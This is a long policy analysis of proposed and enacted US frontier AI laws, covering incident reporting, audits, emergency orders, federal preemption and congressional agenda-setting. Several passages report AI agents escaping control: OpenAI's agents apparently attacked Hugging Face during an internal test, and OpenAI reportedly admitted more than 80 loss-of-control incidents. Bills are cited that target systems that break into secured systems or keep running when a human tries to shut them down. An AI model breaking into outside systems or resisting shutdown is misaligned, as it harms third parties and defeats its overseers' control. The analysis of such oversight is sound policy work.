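Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the spending test keeps the bill focused on a handful of companies and away from startups. But a company that can pay for 10^26 operations isn't a small business in the ordinary sense. The revenue part of the test mainly exempts well-funded laboratories that don't sell much yet, such as the first company in the table. A drafter could cover that company by using the spending test alone.

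Under SB 53, companies in the lowest tier must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They don't have to publish a safety plan or summarize their risk assessments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the same distinction.

The penalty clauses in the California and Illinois laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides a serious incident breaks either law without risking that law's main civil penalty. The FRONTIER Act's penalties for failing to publish or report would apply to frontier developers of every size.

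### Defining the harm

The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a company has to plan for. All the American laws in force or yet to take effect require the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $2 million from each of a thousand businesses in unrelated attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion minimum. Many separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot would also be excluded.

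The laws also exclude risks from information that people could readily find elsewhere. This exclusion makes sense for the contents of a chemistry textbook, but it is harder to apply to a model that gathers scattered public facts into a usable plan, because a developer could argue that each fact was already available. The FRONTIER Act would cover weapons help that "is not publicly available," whereas SB 53 refers to expert-level help, so the federal wording could cover simpler help if nobody else offers it.

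The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths and includes serious effects on fundamental rights, so it can cover discrimination or large-scale manipulation as well as disasters. European law therefore applies the same duties to some present harms and to catastrophic risks. However, a company can't tell from the statute how much discrimination makes a risk systemic.

### Plans and minimum standards

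Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep the ability to shut a model down fully, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. These duties concerned safety itself, so a company could have breached them even if it had completed all its paperwork.

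The framework that SB 53 requires must describe how a large developer sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside evaluators, and protects model weights (the numbers needed to copy a model). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the bill left the standards to the developer. A developer can't lie about its framework, but it may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

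Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks and would review them every year. This would give the government some say over what the frameworks contain. The Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, would determine how strict the requirements were.

The bill also gives outside assessors a standard for judging the biggest developers. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $60 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $20 million on a safeguard that would have halved the risk. A court could still find the developer negligent, because the safeguard would have prevented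 $5 billion of expected harm. The bill's standard could therefore be weaker than ordinary negligence law. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to adopt every safeguard whose cost is reasonable for the risk it removes.

### Reporting incidents

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A first report after three days will often be incomplete, but developers in California and Illinois may amend theirs later, and the federal system would allow this too.

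How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than how quickly it requires a report. In California and Illinois, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition for both loss of control and stolen model weights. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would very likely have had to report a loss of control by July 23. Illinois has a shorter deadline, but its law wouldn't have counted the incident as a loss of control because nobody was hurt.

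The federal bill's weakness is that it doesn't define "loss of control." A coding agent that deletes the wrong file has, in a sense, escaped its user's control, and with penalties of up to $1 million a day, careful companies might report thousands of such trivial events. The bill would work better if it defined the term to cover agents that enter outside systems without permission, resist being stopped, or evade monitoring.

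Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would require more incident reports. It would also make developers disclose recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people, and submit it to audits. The disclosure and audit rules would cover work inside a laboratory even if that work caused no accident and led to no new product for a long time.

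### Auditors and employees

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

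This audit can detect when a company breaks its promises, but it isn't designed to assess whether those promises are too weak. If a framework calls for a single test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the auditor can confirm that the company ran the test but doesn't have to decide whether the test was any good.

The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of large developers. Very large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed, independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The organization would send a report to the government and the company at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond, and the organization would have another week to say whether the plan was good enough. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary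 of Commerce within 72 hours.

A company could still reject the advice. The bill penalizes developers for refusing access or failing to respond, but not directly for leaving out a recommended safeguard. The Under Secretary could write rules that require some corrections.

Developers would choose and pay their own assessors, who might go easy on a client to keep its business. The government could revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill would protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would accept the risk of a $100 billion claim, but that doesn't justify protecting careless assessors as fully as careful ones.

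Employees may notice problems that an auditor misses. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar rules, and in both states a large developer must give whoever reported the problem a monthly update. Both laws protect employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a danger may have to rely on general whistleblower law. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, which is surprising because the bill depends heavily on companies reporting what happens inside them.

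### Penalties

Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue reports an incident 30 days late. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million, about ten minutes of its revenue. Illinois could seek the same amount for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so the maximum penalty would be $30 million.

For a company with $50 billion in worldwide revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion, but fines must be proportionate to the breach, so a late report alone would be unlikely to draw that much. SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of the model. If the company had spent $1 billion on computing power for the model, a first violation could have cost it $100 million, but only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

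Fixed penalties as small as California's work mainly by embarrassing companies and creating evidence for other lawsuits. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, so it still deters the largest developers. It does little against a laboratory without revenue, which is why the EU sets an alternative maximum of €15 million.

The number of possible enforcers also matters. In California and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can seek the main penalties. The federal bill would let the US attorney general sue, as well as any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports. States could then sue when a federal administration didn't want to, although a federal suit over the same violation would put the state suits on hold.

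### Emergency orders

Fines come after a violation, but the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can extend it only by making a new finding each time.

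If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, the developer could request a hearing until March 11. The Secretary would then have up to 30 days, until April 10 at the latest, to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Because the Secretary can't issue a final order while the hearing is pending, the department might have only five days to finish the final order before the provisional one lapsed on April 15.

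Courts couldn't review the provisional order during those weeks, except on a claim that the law was unconstitutional. A judge could set aside a final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The bar on early review limits the harm a slow lawsuit could do in a real emergency, but a mistaken order could stop a company's main product for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence.

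The power may also be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a model meets the definition of imminent risk today even if nobody expects a disaster soon. A clearer test would require evidence that the harm was likely within a stated period or that the developer had already lost control.

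An order would cover modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained largely on its outputs. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, up to ten years in prison. But an order wouldn't remove copies of the weights that other people had already downloaded, and it would bind outsiders only if they knew about it and worked with the developer.

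The bill before the US House of Representatives would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders but leave the government less flexibility in a crisis the sponsors hadn't foreseen.

### Stronger proposals

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies would have to build the shutdown mechanism before any emergency, whereas an emergency order alone assumes that the developer can obey it. But a shutdown ordered after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it, and a switch at the developer's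 data center would not stop copies running elsewhere. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, it would have to reconcile the new shutdown power with the FRONTIER Act's exclusive process.

Testing models before release would let the government intervene earlier. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers above a computation threshold submit their models to a Department of Energy program before selling them. Inspectors could find a problem that the company had missed or hidden. The program would need enough expert staff to keep up with releases. Testing before sale also wouldn't by itself make a company's earlier internal tests safe, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test.

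The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. It would pause advanced AI development and ban the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these were enough, the ban could cover existing systems, since OpenAI's agents have broken into secured systems. If a system had to meet every criterion, a developer could avoid the ban by arguing that its system didn't meet one of them.

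A ban, unlike audits and incident reports, addresses the possibility that no known safeguard will control a much more capable system. It would also do the most harm if that fear is wrong, because it would delay useful systems along with dangerous ones. The pause would last until Congress had created an agency to protect the public, so opponents of the agency could prolong the pause. Representative Ro Khanna plans a related bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. It would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards.

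A drafter has options between SB 53 and a ban. A law could require containment for risky tests, require outside approval of that containment, and create a power to stop a test. Together, these measures would address the weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The FRONTIER Act provides the power to stop a test, and it could provide the standards if the Under Secretary wrote them.

### Enforcement so far

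There is still too little public information to judge how well developers comply with SB 53 or the EU's rules. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports in confidence, and its first public account of them is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires only anonymous, combined information, so the account may show how many incidents the office reviewed but not which companies reported them.

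California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents in more than 80 incidents. If the state's report listed few or none, the most likely explanations would be that the legal definition was too narrow or that companies were reading it narrowly. A low count wouldn't be good evidence that the models had behaved safely.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting outside human control. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. An attorney general who brought such a case would have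 to convince a court of their reading of the framework, and the company could then rewrite the unclear passage as long as it published its reasons within 30 days.

Some developers also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its existing safety policy as voluntary. This is a sensible way to manage legal risk, but it lets a company promise more in public than SB 53 requires. Deception law could still apply to the voluntary promises.

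The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so a contested case would hardly have had time to finish by December. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most leading American developers have signed the voluntary code that explains how to meet the EU's safety duties, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is a promise to comply, and the Commission's first contested evaluations will better show whether the companies have kept it.

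## Deciding which other laws the new law overrides

A federal law on frontier AI could add duties for a handful of companies while canceling state laws that protect millions of people. For example, it could require an outside check on OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons but override a state rule on how chatbots may talk to children. The law's preemption clause determines which state laws it displaces.

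### Express, conflict and floor preemption

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Under express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it overrides. Conflict preemption applies even without such a clause, when nobody could obey both the federal and state laws or when the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

It is hard to predict when courts will find that a state law obstructs a federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal rules had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety systems. The federal statute had a savings clause, which preserved injury claims, but the Court held that the clause didn't rule out conflict preemption. Nine years later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning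 label even though federal regulators had approved the label.

Congress can also choose how much room to leave the states. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, so a state may require $15 but can't let most employers pay $5. A ceiling would stop states from going above the federal standard. A ceiling in a frontier AI law would make the quality of the federal rules much more important, because states couldn't make up for weak ones.

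### Attempts to override state AI laws

The broadest attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Some of those 99 senators may still support other kinds of preemption. By March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the moratorium, was leading a bill that combined preemption with protections for children and intellectual property (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026).

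In November 2025 President Trump and House Republican leaders tried to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defense bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen, which wanted national protections to be a "regulatory floor" instead. The attempt to add the ban also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

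Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force still has to persuade judges that a law is invalid. The threat to funding could discourage legislatures from passing AI laws even if every court challenge fails.

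The White House's legislative framework of March 20, 2026, asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Lennett reports that this standard would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but let states keep their general laws, including those protecting children and consumers, along with their zoning powers and rules for their own use of AI. "Undue" is vague, so the reach of the override would depend on how Congress defines it. The framework also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules, while the FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new official.

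On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the proposal's view that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with ..." Colorado had already replaced that act with a milder one. This conflict argument looks weak against most state laws. States have enforced their own bans on unfair and deceptive practices alongside the FTC Act for decades, and a company can test its software for discrimination without deceiving anyone. The argument would be stronger against a state law that forced a model to give false answers. The civil-liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement wouldn't bind the courts, but companies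 could cite it when they sued.

### The June draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have placed federal duties on large frontier developers in exchange for preempting state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the preemption and the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people use AI.

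The draft's line between development and use would have removed some protections unrelated to catastrophe. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that listed two California laws the draft would have preempted in whole or in part. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which can help artists find out whether a company used their work. The other concerns watermarks on AI-generated content. According to the document, the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." The draft didn't distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's language could preempt all three.

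Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Two software trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO labor federation objected to its preemption of state law, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Some Republicans also disliked it. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

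### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the clause before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Public Knowledge then endorsed the bill, according to a statement from Trahan that Capitol Releases carries. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
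- outside audits and assessments related to catastrophic risks;
- reports to governments about AI safety and security incidents.

Four savings clauses limit this. States could keep general laws that don't target AI developers, laws protecting minors from AI, and rules for their own purchase and use of AI. They could also regulate businesses and people who use AI, including through consumer-protection and civil-rights law, so long as they didn't impose duties on developers about how to build, train, evaluate or release models.

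The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California and Illinois could probably still keep their whistleblower protections, which fall outside the three areas. Read literally, the clause would even let a state require a developer to maintain a shutdown switch, but not to have an outside audit check that the switch works.

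The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after Congress acts, which would leave SB 53 in force, or any obligation beyond federal law, which would override SB 53's disclosure and reporting rules. The ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them supports the broader reading. So does the sponsors' stated aim, but courts give more weight to a statute's words than to a summary from one sponsor's office.

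The preemption in Section 9 of the US House of Representatives bill also covers more companies than the bill's federal duties do. The duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but for Section 9 the bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. Suppose a company trains a biology model with 10^24 operations and the model turns out to be good at designing viruses. The bill would impose no duties on the company, and a state couldn't require it to disclose its tests for catastrophic risk or hire an auditor to check them. Congress could fix this by limiting the preemption to developers that have duties under the bill.

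Section 9 could create another gap because it has no delayed start. Federal statutes normally take effect when they become law, but developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks. States might therefore lose the power to enforce their framework rules months before the federal ones began. Unlike the June draft's preemption, Section 9 also has no expiry date.

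### The November outline

On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would turn Section 9(b) into floor preemption, meaning the bill would override only state laws less protective than itself. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text, and no revised text appears to be public. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

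The text will have to explain how to compare two laws. A state might require incident reports within 48 hours but count only incidents that injure someone, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours but counts every loss of control. The state's deadline is stricter, but its definition of an incident is weaker. The 48-hour deadline could survive for incidents that injure someone if courts compare one duty at a time, but the state could lose it if they compare whole laws.

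Congress has answered this question in different ways for other subjects. Under the federal health-privacy rules, state laws survive if they are "more stringent," and the regulations list what counts as more stringent. The 1999 law on financial privacy leaves the decision to a federal agency. Giving the Commerce Department that decision for AI would let an administration that dislikes state AI laws decide which ones survive. Courts would be more independent, but companies and states might wait years for a ruling.

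The public descriptions of the outline also don't settle what happens to a state law that merely matches the federal one. Such a law could be useful because a state could enforce it when federal officials didn't want to act.

### Three invented state laws

The first hypothetical law makes every large frontier developer hire an outside auditor twice a year to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The second bans romantic role-play between chatbots and users under 18 and requires companies to report cases of self-harm among those users. The third makes employers tell applicants when software screens them and makes the software's developer test it for discrimination.

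| Invented state law | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stricter audits** | Overridden for three years | Overridden with no end date | Probably survives where it is stricter than the federal rule |
| **Chatbots and minors** | Mostly survives, because it concerns use | Survives | Survives if the new text keeps the savings clause for minors |
| **Hiring discrimination** | The employer's duty survives; the developer's may not | Probably survives | Probably survives |

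The invented audit law goes further than the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, so a floor should leave it in force. But the largest developers, which would already face federal assessments every six months, could argue that a second auditor would add paperwork but no protection. A state legislature could avoid duplication by accepting the federal assessment whenever it covered the same requirements.

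The chatbot law is the safest of the three under the introduced bill, because the savings clause for minors has no exception for duties on developers. Extending the law to adults would make it more vulnerable. The bill's area for incident reports includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," which isn't limited to catastrophes, so a company could argue that it covers a report about a suicidal adult. States could reply that they were regulating the use of AI, but OpenAI both develops and deploys its models, so the savings clause for use might not protect a reporting duty imposed on it. Starting in July 2027, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, will require yearly reports on crisis referrals, and it covers adults. A bill about catastrophe could plausibly weaken people's protection from a present harm in this way, and the sponsors could prevent that by limiting the reporting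 area to catastrophic risk.

The employer's duty in the hiring law falls under the savings clause for use. The developer's duty to test for discrimination doesn't, but it doesn't need the clause, because the introduced bill preempts disclosure and audit rules only when they relate to catastrophic risk. The June draft was more likely to preempt this duty, since requiring developers to test software for bias before selling it could count as regulating development.

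None of these results is certain, because the FRONTIER Act's savings clauses limit only Section 9, and conflict preemption would still apply. After a disaster, a developer could argue that a negligence verdict upset the balance between benefits and risks that a federally licensed assessor had approved. The developer would cite *Geier*, and the victims would cite *Wyeth*. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating that neither the Act nor an assessor's approval under it blocks injury claims under state law.

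### The case for one national standard

Companies want a single standard because they sell the same service in every state. Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members are technology companies. At a December 1 panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they need to do it. He warned that differing rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state.

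These costs are real, but they apply less to frontier laws. The three state statutes are already similar, and their heaviest duties fall only on large companies. A developer can often satisfy different deadlines by meeting the shortest one. The argument would be stronger if many states required separate audits under incompatible standards. A federal floor would allow them to do so.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. If federal taxes take about 17 percent of national income, that revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in additional output, or nearly 1 percent of the country's likely output over the decade. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Broadband Breakfast notes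 that his savings estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

State laws could plausibly slow AI adoption, since some businesses will delay using AI if they don't know which rules apply. The estimated size of the effect is much harder to believe without independent evidence. Clear rules could also speed adoption by making customers more willing to trust AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show how much Section 9(b) would save. The federal budget gain also leaves out what people would lose if states stopped protecting them from discrimination or fraud.

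EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, accepted at the same panel that federal law could bring consistency. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave any direct clash to ordinary conflict preemption. His approach would give companies one standard in practice if the federal law was strong enough that states had little reason to add to it, but it wouldn't guarantee one, because states could still pass stricter rules.

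Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, argued on the panel that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That division makes sense, and it would leave much of what his own frontier bill covers to the federal government. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the bill, HB 286, which died in the Utah Senate this year after the White House opposed it. The bill would have required safety plans from the largest developers, incident reports within 15 days, and plans for protecting children from popular chatbots.

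If Fiefia brought the same bill back and Utah passed it, Section 9(b) as introduced would block its requirements for safety plans and incident reports. The child-protection plans would probably survive. Even a federal floor might not preserve the 15-day deadline, because the federal deadline is shorter. But a floor would let Utah change its definition of a reportable incident when new kinds of accident appeared. Under a ceiling, the state would have to wait for Congress to act, or for a federal agency if the federal law allowed it.

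Fiefia also attacked the June draft's three-year preemption period, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies more strongly to the introduced bill's preemption, which is narrower but permanent.

Lawmakers still hadn't agreed on preemption in early December, according to the Associated Press. At the panel, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect the president to sign one within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

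## Getting legislators to take up a proposal

A bill with sensible definitions and a careful preemption clause may still never get a vote. Members of the Congress that ended in January 2025 introduced more than 15,000 bills, and fewer than 300 became law. Most of the others died because the people who controlled the schedule didn't give them time. Political scientists call the competition for that time agenda-setting, and a few have studied how it works for AI.

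### Joining a problem, a solution and a political moment

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how proposals reach the agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. He described three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a matter for government, often because of an accident, a scandal or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard those that seem unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to legislators. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. A proposal reaches the agenda when somebody joins all three streams, and Kingdon thought the chance to do so usually passed quickly.

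Proposals often predate the events that draw attention to them. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill aimed largely at high drug prices when Americans learned, in July 1962, how narrowly their country had avoided thalidomide. By October, Congress had passed a drug law that left out most of his price measures. The law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, although the concern about thalidomide was its safety.

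Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, had likewise published their first draft the month before the attack on Hugging Face that they now cite. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that senators revived an older AI safety bill in September. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a newer proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out how organizations can find, track and control AI agents.

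A concern tends not to become policy unless it comes with a workable proposal. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's framework to 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Officials often mentioned ethics, but the events and statistics they cited were mostly about economics and foreign competition, and their ethical concerns often led to no specific policy. Concerns about privacy came closer to producing policy than concerns about inequality. One possible reason is that engineers can offer technical fixes for privacy, while reducing inequality would require changes that many American politicians oppose.

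### Long neglect and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) why legislatures pay attention to subjects so unevenly. A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to specialized committees, agencies and the groups with the most at stake. The people involved usually share a view of the subject and see little reason to change the policy, so it may stay nearly the same for years. Policy can change a great deal in a short time when critics persuade outsiders to see the subject differently, or take it to a different committee or a court.

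Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s American politicians mostly associated it with progress and cheap electricity. A single joint committee of Congress dominated the subject, together with an agency that both promoted and regulated the industry. Critics later won hearings before other committees and drew attention to accidents and waste. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. The industry had therefore lost its privileged position before its most famous American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979.

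The theory explains bursts of attention better than it predicts them, and these bursts don't always produce laws. It also assumes that attention is scarce, but leaves open whether concern about AI catastrophes displaces concern about present harms or adds to it.

### September 2026

Lawmakers were already worried about AI before the attack on Hugging Face. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House roundtable in April at which Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction." Other members asked about AI-generated pornography and about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. By July, around 40 members of Congress (about 7 percent) had publicly discussed either the loss of human control over AI or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, up from only a handful by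 early 2023. Members who have discussed these risks may still not vote for a law to address them.

The biggest surge in congressional interest came in September, nearly eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). His warning spread widely online. Within days, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals (Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Republican Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee,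 called the subject "scary stuff" on a daytime talk show.

A policy adviser told the newspaper that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That may be true of many individual members, but prominent AI scientists had testified to the Senate about catastrophic risks in 2023. Coxon was an insider with a personal story, and he spoke after an alarming public attack by AI agents. Nobody can separate the effect of his warning from that of the attack. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive added to the effect of both by calling for slower development.

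Congress now had a problem and several bills to choose from, but the political conditions were poor. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson said that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race with China, and President Trump called the fears a "hoax." On September 15, a bipartisan group of ten representatives asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes them as saying that Congress "may not receive another warning shot." Johnson canceled that Thursday's votes, and the recess began a day early.

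A dramatic event helps a bill most when the two are clearly connected. Suppose a chip company's chief executive were caught in an espionage scandal. The scandal could strengthen efforts to control chip exports, but it would have no obvious connection to audits of AI models. A senator might try to connect them by arguing that the scandal showed why Congress had to regulate technology companies. Kingdon would call that senator a policy entrepreneur, someone who works to join a problem to a solution.

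### Committees, caucuses and staff

The House sends each bill to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. A committee's chair normally decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote, and party leaders then decide whether it reaches the floor. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but this rarely works. Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups therefore asked the Democratic leaders to keep allies of big technology companies from becoming chairs, Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The groups wanted chairs who would support binding rules, oppose federal preemption of stronger state laws, and refuse money from the industry's super PACs.

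AI falls under many congressional committees. Commerce committees handle industry, judiciary committees handle liability, and others handle defense, labor and schools. A select committee could bring these subjects together. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January 2027, had not ruled one out as of October. But Lau and colleagues cite a November report that some of the Democrats about to lead committees were trying to stop a select committee because they didn't want to lose control of their subjects. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer hasn't given his view on a joint committee.

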